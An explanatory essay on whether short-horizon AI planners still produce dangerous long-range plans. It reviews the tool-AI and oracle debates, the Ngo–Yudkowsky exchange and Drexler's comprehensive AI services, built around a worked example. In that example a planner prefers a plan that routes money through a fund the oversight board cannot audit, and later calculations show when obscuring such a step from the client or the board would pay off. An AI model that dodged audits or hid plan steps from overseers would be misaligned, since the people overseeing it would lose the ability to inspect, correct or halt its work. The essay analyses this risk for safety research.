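# Long-range plans from short-horizon AI planners: is the danger in the plan?

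## Short-horizon planners and long-range plans

An AI planner is a computer program that takes a description of an aim and returns a plan for reaching it. A plan is a written sequence of actions, possibly with conditions and branches, for someone or something else, the executor, to carry out. The executor may be a government department, a contractor, another AI system or several of these together. Route-finding software is a familiar example of a planner. A driver enters a destination, the program compares routes and shows the best one, and the driver follows it.

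Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns agents, systems that act in the world themselves to pursue a goal. A planner seems much less dangerous because its owners can run it for a few minutes on a single request and then switch it off, without ever having to train or reward it on anything that happens after it answers. Such a short-horizon (or "myopic") planner neither gains nor loses from the results of its plan. It may still choose a plan because that plan should do well over many years, and some writers argue that choosing plans this way introduces harmful steps that nobody requested. They worry most about steps that weaken oversight, the ability of responsible people to inspect, correct or stop an undertaking. Plan-carried danger is harm that comes from what a plan contains, regardless of what the planner wants or gains. Writers on AI safety have disagreed for more than a decade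 about how much of it to expect and what would remove it.

### Three horizons

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "horizon" for three things: how long the planner runs, how far ahead its training or reward reaches, and how far into the future it counts outcomes when scoring a plan. The first two can be very short while the third is very long.

A route-finding program is a short-horizon planner that makes long-range plans. The computation takes about a second, but it minimises an arrival time that may be six hours away. If the company trains the program, it can correct the travel-time estimates against journeys that ended last year, without rewarding the program when today's driver arrives.

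A chess program may spend a minute on a move and choose it for a position thirty moves later. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a system "consequentialist" if it chooses actions by their predicted consequences. It counts a chess program that searches far ahead as consequentialist within the narrow domain of the board.

For longer undertakings the same thing works through prediction. Write *p* for a candidate plan and *V* for the client's measure of success. A planner asked for a ten-year programme can give each candidate the score

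score(*p*) = E[ *V*(the world in year 10), if the executor carries out *p* ]

where E stands for the average over the futures that the planner's model of the world considers possible, weighted by their probability. The planner's search turns up some number of candidates, and it prints the one with the highest score. The result is an outcome-scored plan. The ten years appear inside *V* and nowhere else. The model can learn how long programmes tend to go from the records of programmes that finished decades ago, and a developer can grade its forecasts of those old cases within minutes. What the planner's own answer goes on to cause never enters the training.

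A developer could easily lengthen a planner's training horizon without noticing. If the developer waits three years, sees which of the planner's programmes succeeded and retrains it on the results, its training horizon becomes three years and it is no longer a short-horizon planner. A system can also run for much longer than the period it considers, as with a trading program that runs for months and judges each order by the next few seconds.

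| System | How long it runs | How far its training or reward reaches | How far ahead it scores outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route finder | About a second | No further than its answer | Hours |
| Trading program | Months | Seconds after each order | Seconds |
| Planner for a ten-year programme | An hour | No further than its answer | Ten years |

Keeping the first two horizons short helps, because a planner that gains nothing from later events has no reason of its own to keep itself running or to steer its clients toward a future it prefers. But "myopic" usually refers only to those two horizons, so a system described that way could still produce plans with any purpose or content.

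### The crop-disease programme

Suppose a ministry of agriculture asks a planning service for a ten-year programme to eradicate a disease that is ruining a staple crop. The service is a short-horizon planner. It runs for an hour, returns a document and stops, and its developers never train or reward it on how the programme turns out. It scores each candidate programme by the predicted chance that the disease will be gone from the country at the end of the tenth year.

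Any serious candidate plan will require many executors to do a lot of work long after the planner has stopped. Officials have to replace seed stocks and enforce quarantines, contractors have to destroy infected fields, and the ministry may hand the scheduling to AI agents.

An independent board oversees the programme. It may inspect farms and records, require changes, or halt the programme. It might do so for a good reason, such as a pesticide turning up in village wells, or for a poor one, such as a shift in political mood. The score does not depend on the board's reason. If the board halts the programme in year four, the disease probably stays in the soil either way. The ministry did not mention the board in its request because nobody there thought it necessary.

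The best-scoring programme may include a step that makes the board less able to halt it. An ordinary-looking reorganisation in year two could be enough, if it sends inspection reports through the programme's own office and they reach the board late and shortened. The planner could choose this step without disliking the board, using only an estimate of how often boards halt programmes.

The usual reason to expect such steps is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals make similar intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, AI safety researcher Alexander Turner gives the working definition that "most AI goals incentivize similar actions (like seeking power)". This definition applies to systems that have goals, and the planning service may have none. The reference entry *Instrumental convergence*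 says instead that when something selects a strategy because it expects the strategy to bring about a later state, widely different target states can lead to very similar strategies. The entry adds that the tendency strengthens with skill, since two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak engines with their own quirks. The planning service does select plans by their expected results, so the second definition at least covers it. Turner objects to treating the two claims as interchangeable. He considers the belief that the space of plans is itself dangerous to be a related but distinct claim that needs its own argument.

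### Tool AI and oracles, 2012 to 2014

The present debate goes back to a charity review. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped run, would not recommend the institute, which was devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that it neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", which he had already discussed in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters.

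Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky then reduced the distinction between tools and agents to two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well. The tool can also report that more data would help, and leave people to collect it. He argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, so they can leave out the execution and have something extraordinarily useful that is far safer than an agent. He considered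 it a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" anything, and saw no reason to expect deception from it.

This is a strong argument about deception, but both sets of instructions begin by finding the action that maximises *P*. If that action contains a harmful step, the agent takes the step and the tool prints it. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might misinterpret a question, score the options poorly and rank the wrong one first. Such errors matter little for a drive across town, because the driver can see the route and turn round. Readers of a ten-year programme with several hundred steps can check much less for themselves, so spotting a problem depends on the summary and on whoever reads it.

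Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year. *Superintelligence 16*, a post from an online reading group, summarizes his main point as the claim that it is not easy to formally specify a tool AI that causes no catastrophe. He said the proposal left unexplained how four components would work: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a search that finds good plans without checking every possible one, and a way of explaining the result. He pressed hardest on the explanation. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. A designer can require that people understand the plan, but then the program is selecting for an effect on people's minds, which creates new ways to fail.

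Stuart Armstrong, who also answered Karnofsky, imagines in *Tools versus agents* that a very capable tool might print a ranked list whose top entries are minor variations on a few horrifying solutions, so many of them that the acceptable ones might not appear at all. He still thought the list worth having, since it would show users that they had asked the wrong question and let them adjust the tool. Less obvious harm is harder to deal with. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports Armstrong's further point that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about, or present the suggestion in the most attractive light. The essay also observes that countless drivers follow Google Maps' routes, which changes the traffic itself, so a tool of that kind has large effects on the world through the people who act on its output.

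Some of the trouble with summaries depends on what the tool searches for. *Superintelligence 16* compares a tool that searches for a plan you could carry out with one that searches for words it could say to you to bring about the same result. The second will favour persuasive words, while the first has no reason to favour persuasive plans. Its score is acceptance-conditioned, meaning that it assumes the client accepts the plan, so a plan that sounds bad enough for you to reject still scores above a more appealing plan that achieves less. The formula for the ten-year programme has this property, since it rates each plan on the assumption that the executor carries it out. This removes the incentive to disguise a bad step, but the plan may still contain one, and the post acknowledges that a reader may fail to notice the perverse way in which the instructions would work out. In the crop-disease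 case, the planner has no incentive to hide the reorganisation of year two or to draw attention to it.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these proposals together in a 2014 book on superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In his classification, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, as summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*. A tool is a system that its makers did not design for goal-directed behaviour. The two are similar for this report's purposes because, as Arbital points out, many proposals for using oracles involve asking them for plans that people then carry out.

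When nobody knows how to do a task, the programmer writes down what would count as success and has the program search for a solution. Bostrom's central point about tools was that a sufficiently powerful search may find a solution that meets this description in a way nobody intended. An agent would act on that solution directly, while an oracle would only report it, but a user who follows the report gets the same result.

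Bostrom illustrated the tendency with a search that an experimenter had set up to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that such circuits normally need. The winning design looked as though it should not work, but it turned out to be a crude radio receiver. It used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplified them. The search only tested circuits and kept those that met the criterion, so the case shows how a process without motives can produce an unintended solution. It is weaker evidence about long-range plans. The experimenter could test each circuit on the spot, whereas a planner has to select a ten-year programme on predictions alone, and errors in those predictions may spoil the harmful plans along with the useful ones.

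He also described another way a tool could go wrong, while it is still running. A sophisticated search may plan its own work, and could find that it would do better with more computers or with nobody around to interrupt it. The danger in this case is that an agent forms inside the tool. Keeping the run short, on fixed hardware and without outside access, limits what that agent could do. These precautions don't address a harmful step in the document the tool produces, because that step takes effect only when people follow it.

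This debate has produced four answers. The first is that the danger is in the plan. A speaker in the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that most of the plans likely to achieve something hard, such as curing cancer, involve acquiring resources, whoever draws them up. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI can take the form of many task-focused services under human guidance, and that these bounded services avoid the classic risks of a single goal-pursuing agent. Other writers would change how plans are scored, so that the choice depends on whether a reviewer, or a model of one, judges the plan good now, not on a forecast of distant results. Others would get the plan from a predictive model by asking what people would probably have written or done given that things turned out well.

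## The case that the plan itself is dangerous

The argument starts from how a planner chooses. Arbital divides choice by consequences into four parts: predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions that should lead to the high-ranking ones, and outputting those actions. For the planning service in the crop-disease case, they amount to one selection rule:

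output the plan with the highest expected success, assuming that the executor carries it out

This rule depends only on the client's aim and on what happens in the world once someone acts on the plan, not on the planner's own incentives. Developers can shorten the planner's run and cut it off from all later rewards, but the rule stays the same, so the planner will keep selecting the same plans.

This makes the planner "consequentialist", a word that has nothing to do here with the moral theory of the same name.

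A strong planner also leaves less to habit. Arbital points out that we can describe a weak chess program by its habits, such as often moving pawns or trying to control the centre. Once the program plays well above the human level, the only description that still holds is that it makes moves that lead to a win. Human officials include an oversight board in a programme partly because the law requires it and partly because it is customary. Neither reason applies to a planner that keeps only what raises the score, so the board's powers stay in its plan only if they help to eradicate the disease or if removing them would take more effort than it saves.

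### Two programmes for the ministry

Suppose the service's search has come down to two programmes with the same quarantines and the same replacement of seed stocks.

Under Plan A, the board keeps its power to halt the programme. The planner's model gives a 0.9 chance that the board lets the programme run for the full ten years, and a 0.8 chance that an uninterrupted programme eradicates the disease. A halted programme always fails, so Plan A scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

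Plan B pays the contractors through a separate fund that the board cannot audit. Without the accounts, the board never finds grounds to halt the programme, so it always runs to the end. Setting up the fund takes some staff away from the fields, which lowers the chance of success by 0.02, so Plan B scores 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78.

The rule selects B, and the planner gains nothing from this. An inspector would find only an estimate in the planner that boards halt one programme in ten, and no hostility to the board.

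The result doesn't depend on the board halting programmes often. Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *s* the chance that an uninterrupted programme succeeds, and *c* the amount by which getting round the board lowers the plan's score. Plan A scores (1 − *h*)*s* and Plan B scores *s* − *c*, so B wins whenever *c* is less than *hs*. Here *hs* is 0.08, so the planner would accept any way round the board that lowered the score by less than eight percentage points. With *c* at its actual value of 0.02, B would still win if the board halted only one programme in thirty, since the break-even rate is one in forty. B's advantage also grows with *s*. If *s* were only 0.2, *hs* would be 0.02 and the planner would gain nothing from the fund.

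The choice of Plan B depends on the fund staying in place. A newspaper might expose the fund, and the scandal might end the programme. If the planner put the chance of that above about one in thirteen, Plan B would fall below 0.72 and the rule would pick Plan A. This is somewhat reassuring in a country with an active press, but a longer search might find an arrangement that is less likely to be exposed.

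### The 2021 exchange

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky argued over planners of this sort in September 2021, in typed conversations that Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later published. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two. Yudkowsky believed that soon after anyone could build an AI able to destroy the world, many people could, and that somebody would first have to use AI to prevent this. They were discussing AI powerful enough to do that, and Yudkowsky's stand-in for such a task was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every graphics processor on Earth.

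Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans that people see. He also could not see why routing the output through people should matter. If a superintelligence designed nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and having people read them and retype them into an email.

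He had already answered proposals like Ngo's in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued there that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick an answer out of all possible responses. A point he made in 2021 applies even if a developer tries to meet that objection by building a planner with very tame habits of thought.

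Yudkowsky asked Ngo to imagine a time machine with no mind, which emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips existing later. (Paperclips are the field's stock example of an arbitrary goal.) If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine will emit instructions for building them. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger comes from the search being strong and effective, whatever the details of the process. The example is useful because the machine has no psychology to argue about. But the machine also searches perfectly, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that a superintelligence would be nowhere near as powerful. He claimed only that a superintelligence would not overlook a strategy that people can already see, and an audit-proof fund is such a strategy.

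Ngo suggested several ways a planner might not fit this picture. One was that a planning system could perhaps arrive at plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". A plan is a path through time to some outcome, and in his view this makes planning consequentialist however the system does it.

A more promising suggestion of Ngo's was a system that takes any described situation and goal, including hypothetical ones, and returns a plan that would work there. He thought this differed from an agent trying to achieve things in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. He also pointed out that a user could describe the real world as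 the hypothetical situation and get a real-world plan without changing anything inside the planner. Nate Soares, who was moderating, noted that this planner would still only describe plans, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said that "one line of outer shell command" would remove it.

The service in the crop-disease case is very close to Ngo's hypothetical planner. It has no stake in the actual ministry and would give the same answer about an imaginary one. Ngo's distinction captures this, but it doesn't make Plan B safe, because the ministry and the board that the plan evades are real.

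Ngo also asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of nanosystems that spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal. But a planner can produce Plan B without manipulating its client at all, because it can describe the fund openly on page 140.

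### Shah's paraphrase and the rock

Two months later Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly digest of AI safety research, sent both men a draft summary of their conversation. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces the emails. Shah's paraphrase of Yudkowsky's reply about systems that only state plans sums up the whole position: "It is the plan itself that is risky". Shah explained that a system might make a plan for a goal other than the one people meant, and that following this plan without understanding it could still cause extinction.

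Yudkowsky asked Shah not to describe any of this as his "main argument", because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things to someone else. He also objected to a clause saying the optimization would be dangerous even if no "agent" specifically wanted the goal. He said he would never put his view that way and would rather drop the word "agent". In the version he published in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Shah kept the sentence about the plan, presented the argument as Yudkowsky's "in this dialogue", and left out the clause about agents.

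Shah had allowed that leaving plans unexecuted might be a small improvement. Yudkowsky replied that it was no significant improvement if the plans were supposed to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. The plans could instead be so weak that people carrying them out would cause nothing inhumanly large, but then the AI would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning as harmless and as useless as one. He had made the same point to Ngo in September, when he offered to build a very safe rock for anyone who could save the world with one. He also gave Ngo an example of a safe high-level plan, a one-line program that prints an instruction to save the world. That plan is both safe and useless because nothing had to work hard to find it.

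This is a good reply to anyone who wants a world-saving plan from a machine and thinks it is safe because the machine only prints it. It is much weaker as an argument about planners in general, because a great deal of valuable work falls between saving the world and being useless. A programme that rids a country of a crop disease would be very valuable, and no part of it need be inhumanly large. Ngo expected people to use systems of roughly human ability first to create wealth and produce scientific advances. Yudkowsky did not dispute that such systems could exist, but he expected the period between them and world-destroying ones to be short, "less than 5 years, say", and he thought nothing done with them would be enough to change the outcome. The dilemma therefore rests partly on a forecast about timing, and someone who expects a longer period of moderately capable planners has less reason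 to accept it.

Moderate plans can also be dangerous in themselves. Plan B belongs to a modest programme and still removes a check on the ministry. The 0.72 against 0.78 calculation explains why a harmful step turns up in a plan, while the dilemma concerns how large the harm could be. The harm from a moderate plan can be moderate too, and people might recover from it. A government that learned from the first few audit-proof funds could write its next request more carefully.

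Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is a major worry, and that people will build systems that produce these plans. But he thought the reasoning is dangerous only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal, and that developers have a fair chance of aiming it at a good enough goal without much effort. He also thought that people carrying out a plan might notice where it was leading. The crop-disease case doesn't fit this view easily. Eradicating the disease is a good goal, and the ministry gets what it asked for, but the trouble comes from what the request leaves out. The "bad" goals would therefore have to include good goals that somebody has stated incompletely, and most requests are incomplete in this way.

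In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares have since argued for the wider conclusion that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### Random plans and ranked lists

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave the boldest version of the claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. The only other thing we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. His example was fast whole-brain emulation, software that runs a working copy of a human brain. Bensinger held that pressing a button to execute this plan would kill all humans, with very high probability. In symbols, he claimed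 that

P(deadly, given success) = (weight of plans that succeed and kill everyone) ÷ (weight of all plans that succeed)

is close to 1.

Bensinger gave three reasons. First, the goal is so hard that any plan for it will usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats. Third, humans are both a source of resources and a potential threat, because our bodies, food, water and air are resources and we might build a rival AI. He concluded that the danger comes from the task itself, not from anything about agents or self-awareness.

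This is a thought experiment, since nobody can draw such a sample, and its conclusion is only as good as the three reasons. Applying it to a real planner takes a further step, because nobody intends to run plans drawn at random. Bensinger argued that current machine learning is on course to produce things more like random plans than like the plans a civilisation of brilliant humans would write, though he conceded in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He thinks people are relaxed about plans because the ones they encounter are weak or come from human minds, which have a lot in common.

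Bensinger's claim is about the share of successful plans that are deadly, but the rule selects only the plan with the top score, which may not be typical. Plan B would still be selected if every other candidate left the board alone. The top plan could also be harmless even if 99% of the successful plans were harmful. So critics such as Turner, who asks for a separate argument that the space of plans is dangerous, could be right about most plans, and the ministry could still get a harmful one.

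The LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by Raemon, tries to explain why Ngo and Yudkowsky had failed to settle the matter. It paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth's character asks the reader to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work, with nobody choosing a plan or carrying one out. He says that most plans near the top acquire resources in ways unfriendly to human values. He thinks the difficulty lies in searching the list for a good plan, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that decides and acts.

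He thinks it is far too hopeful to expect that half of 100 plans from an oracle would be reasonable, because it takes few bits to specify consequentialism and a great many to specify human values. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each bit that a plan must get right by luck halves the share of plans that qualify. If an acceptable plan had to get 20 such bits right, about one plan in a million would qualify, and a batch of 100 would have roughly a one in ten thousand chance of containing any. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The halving also assumes that nothing in the search favours acceptable plans, whereas a planner that had learned from millions of plans written by people would have many of those bits built in.

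In a comment on the post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with eight other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument can be worded the same way for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He was willing to grant that it holds for taking over the galaxy. Nothing in the dialogue explained whether curing cancer belongs with the tasks for which the argument fails or those for which it holds. One commenter suggested that safety depends on a task's difficulty and its isolation from the real world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

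Garrett Baker gave a more useful answer in the same discussion. Chess programs are safe, he wrote, because they work in a world of only board positions, where a designer can say exactly what the goal is. A general system that knows about the outside world could improve its chances by interfering with the opponent, and a designer would find it far harder to rule out all such interference. We can therefore ask whether the planner's model includes the people and institutions that could affect the result, which is a more definite question than how difficult the task is. The crop-disease planner's model must include them, because nobody can plan quarantines without considering farmers, contractors and officials. Once the model also includes the board, finding Plan B takes no great intelligence. Difficulty still affects the size of the danger, as Yudkowsky held, but a fairly ordinary planner could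 go wrong in a small way.

### What the argument depends on

The argument needs a strong search, a long-range score that omits oversight, and somebody or something that carries out the plan.

A search is strong partly because it is broad. A planner that only ranked three drafts from the ministry's own staff would probably never consider the separate fund. Suppose one candidate in a thousand contains a workable way around the board. A search through 10 independent candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one, a search through 1,000 has about a 63% chance, and a search through 10,000 will almost certainly find several.

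The search must also be accurate enough to detect the advantage. Plan B is only 0.06 better than Plan A, and forecasts of ten-year programmes are rough. If the planner's estimate for each plan had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would rank B above A about two times in three. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it would do so 98 times in 100. Developers are working hard to improve forecasting, but better forecasts make the planner more likely to choose the harmful plan.

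The ministry could try to repair the score by giving a credit of *v* when the board halts a programme, on a scale where eradicating the disease counts as 1. Plan A then scores 0.72 + 0.1*v* and beats Plan B only if *v* is above 0.6, so the ministry would have to treat stopping the programme as worth more than half of complete success. But an uninterrupted programme is worth 0.8 on average, so if *v* is above 0.8, the planner scores higher when the board halts the programme and will start to prefer plans that provoke a halt. The credit therefore has to fall between 0.6 and 0.8, and both limits change with the estimates in the model, so a credit that worked for this programme might fail for the next one.

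A simpler repair is to shorten the period over which plans are scored. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues for non-agentic AI, includes among its precautions limiting an AI to planning over a short horizon, to reduce its ability to make complex and dangerous plans. Unlike a short run or a short training horizon, this restricts how far ahead the system counts outcomes, so it affects the selection rule. If the service scored only the first year's results, and the board never halted a programme before year two, including the fund would lower a plan's score by 0.02 and bring no gain. But the ministry would lose the planner's advice on the other nine years, which is the advice it wanted.

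Finally, a plan does harm only when it is carried out, and some systems carry out plans automatically. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes "language agents", in which a user states an aim in ordinary words, a language model develops a plan, and the surrounding software implements it and updates it as results come in. Nobody has to approve the separate fund in that arrangement. In the ministry, officials would have to set up the fund themselves, and they might read page 140 and refuse. They could then follow the rest of the document unchanged. Since the two programmes are otherwise the same, their chance of eradicating the disease would be 0.72, as in Plan A.

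## The reply from comprehensive AI services

In 2019, two years before Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversations, Drexler argued that people could safely get plans from superintelligent systems. He wrote his report at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and called the future it describes comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Shah, who summarised the report that year, defines a service as an AI system that does some task and delivers a limited result using limited time and resources. One service might translate a book. Another might design new services, so Drexler expects the whole collection to be able to do whatever a single general AI could do. The ministry's planner, which runs for an hour on one request, is a service by this definition.

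A useful design system has to model the outside world, form plans and discuss them with people. Drexler acknowledges that these abilities make an oracle hazardous in the classic accounts, but he still expects great demand for such systems. He thinks engineers have good reasons not to build what the classic accounts assume, which is one general agent that does all this work by trying to bring about whatever state of the world best fits the request.

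### The parts of a design service

His worked example is engineering design, which he treats as a concrete kind of planning. He divides the work like this:

1. A conversational interface turns the client's words, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal description of what the client wants.
2. A second level turns that description into a formal specification, going back and forth over the objectives, the constraints and the general approach.
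3. The core generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints, including general constraints that nobody stated.
4. Designs that pass an AI-assisted screening and compare well with their competitors may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs.

A shared library stores earlier designs for reuse, and separate systems develop and upgrade the service. Human engineers organise their work in much the same way. A single opaque agent would have to do all these jobs internally, which in Drexler's view would hide the complexity without reducing it.

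Drexler then points out that no component has the task of optimising its own structure or "a utility function over states of the world". A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, so a system that optimises one has a reason to interfere with anything that affects that number. Drexler's components have narrower jobs, and developers keep an interface because it captures requests well and a simulator because it predicts well. Anything else a component does wastes computing time, so pressure for efficiency discourages it.

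This is a good argument that no component will start scheming for its own ends, but it does little about Plan B. The core of the ministry's service scores programmes by the predicted chance that the disease will be gone in year ten. That score assigns numbers to states of the world, as a utility function does, even if nobody calls it one. The separate fund serves the task because it raises the chance of success. According to Shah's summary, a bounded service will not have the usual instrumental subgoals unless they help with the task before the bound is reached. That exception applies here, because the ministry's bound is ten years away and the board can halt the programme at any point before then.

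Engineering is also an easier example than the ministry's. A program that designs bridges simulates only loads and materials, so, like the chess programs in Garrett Baker's argument, it models no outside institutions that its plans could weaken.

Drexler's architecture gives people several chances to stop Plan B. The interface could ask whether the programme may change who audits it, and the answer would become a constraint. Drexler also wants the service to use what it has learned about human approval and disapproval to add considerations the client forgot, and to report risks and perverse consequences to regulators as well as users, which here would include the board. An agent that kept its plan to itself would give people none of these chances. But each of them works only if some component recognises that a payment arrangement is also a way to bypass the auditors.

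Drexler tests his view on medical research, a much broader task. He quotes a draft by Soares, which warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would develop cancer research as one task for one system. Different services would model cells, run experiments, compare proposals or manage projects. Patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures would keep their roles. Law and institutional rules already require humans to oversee treatment and experiments on living subjects, so he counts oversight as part of the task.

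On this view, the ministry's mistake was to ask for the disease to be eradicated without mentioning the board. A specification that included the board's audit as part of the job would rule out Plan B. This approach is sensible, but it depends on someone knowing which institutions to include. Medicine has had decades of scandals and legislation to work that out, while a ministry running its first eradication programme may have far fewer precedents.

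### Advice and its acceptance

Drexler separately argues that an adviser that optimises its advice to produce a result will also optimise it to be accepted, since rejected advice has no effect. He expects such an adviser, at a minimum, to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to manipulate fallible clients into choosing the supposedly best policy.

His remedy is the acceptance-conditioned score, which the ministry's planner already uses. Let *p* be the plan and *d* the wording that describes it. If a rejected plan achieves nothing, the two scores are

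unconditional score = P(client accepts *p*, given *d*) × E[ *V*, if the executor carries out *p* ]

acceptance-conditioned score = E[ *V*, if the executor carries out *p* ]

The wording appears only in the first score, which it can raise by making acceptance more likely.

Suppose the ministry would accept Plan A with probability 0.95. It would accept Plan B with probability 0.2 if the document described the fund openly, and 0.9 if a dull paragraph on payment arrangements obscured the fund's purpose.

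| Programme and description | Chance of acceptance | Unconditional score | Acceptance-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684 | 0.72 |
| Plan B, described openly | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.156 | 0.78 |
| Plan B, described obscurely | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.702 | 0.78 |

A planner that uses the unconditional score will choose Plan B and obscure the fund, as it would whenever the obscure wording had more than about an 88% chance of getting past the ministry. Under the acceptance-conditioned score, both descriptions of Plan B get 0.78, so the planner no longer gains by hiding the step. It still prefers the plan that contains that step.

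Removing that reward helps considerably, because a developer can now require plain descriptions separately, and the planner can meet that requirement without lowering its score. Under the unconditional score, the same requirement would cut Plan B from 0.702 to 0.156, so the planner would have a strong incentive to satisfy it in form only.

But the acceptance-conditioned score also discards useful information. The 0.2 in the table is a forecast that the ministry will object once it understands the fund. If a developer could guarantee open descriptions, the unconditional score would use that forecast and select Plan A, by 0.684 to 0.156. The acceptance-conditioned planner ignores the forecast and gives the ministry Plan B, so the ministry itself has to read the plan and object.

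The calculation also assumes that the wording affects only the client's decision, but the board may read the document too. Suppose that describing the fund openly created a 30% chance that the board would have it scrapped after the ministry had accepted the plan. The programme would then face the usual risk of a halt with its staff already depleted, and its chance of success would fall to about 0.70. Plan B would score 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.70, or about 0.76, if described openly, against 0.78 for the obscure version. The planner would again have a reason to obscure the fund, this time from the board. Drexler's remedy is aimed at preventing manipulation of the client, so a developer who wanted to protect other readers would have to hold their reactions fixed as well.

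Drexler acknowledges that avoiding manipulation does not rule out options that meet the objective in a perverse way. He notes that the burden of avoiding them "rests on the quality of the options and their assessment". Plan B is such an option, so his reply to the charge that the danger is in the plan depends on assessment, which his advice rule does not supply.

He also expects competition to undermine the rule. If developers succeed by attracting demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will win. He compares this to news stories that get attention by being false. In the ministry's market, a third programme might have only a 0.3 chance of eradicating the disease but look so good on paper that 99% of clients would accept it. If a developer retrained its service on clients' choices, the training would favour that programme over both A and B. Clients decide within days or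 weeks, so a slightly longer training horizon would be enough to reward persuasion again.

Drexler's third concession is that oversight in general has limits. He considers effective human oversight valuable in design because its role is to get people what they want. But he writes that it is "not enough to avoid enormous problems", because systems that provide what people think they want can still have bad results. For example, the ministry could read page 140, fully understand the fund and welcome it.

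### Choosing from a menu

If a planner produces only one plan, the client can do little except accept or refuse it. Drexler would have the planner offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, because people's preferences do not always reduce to a known or consistent utility function. He suggests judging the options by Pareto optimality, which means keeping each option unless another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

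A menu could make a large difference to the ministry. Suppose it lists each programme's chance of success and whether the board keeps its power to audit. Plan B is more likely to succeed, but Plan A preserves the board's power to audit, so both stay on the menu. Officials can then see that keeping the board informed lowers the chance of success by six percentage points, which many ministries would accept.

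If the menu compares plans only on success and cost, and Plans A and B cost the same, Plan A drops off because Plan B scores higher on success. Officials then never learn that Plan A was an option. They can see both plans only if someone thinks to add auditing as a criterion.

Adding every criterion that might matter would make the menu very long. Suppose a search found 1,000 programmes whose ranks on different criteria were independent. On average, seven or eight would survive a Pareto test on two criteria, about 29 on three and about 76 on four. Real criteria are related, so the true numbers would differ, but a menu that covered most of what a country cares about would probably need a further round of selection before anyone could read it. The person or system making that selection would have much of the influence that the menu was meant to leave with the ministry.

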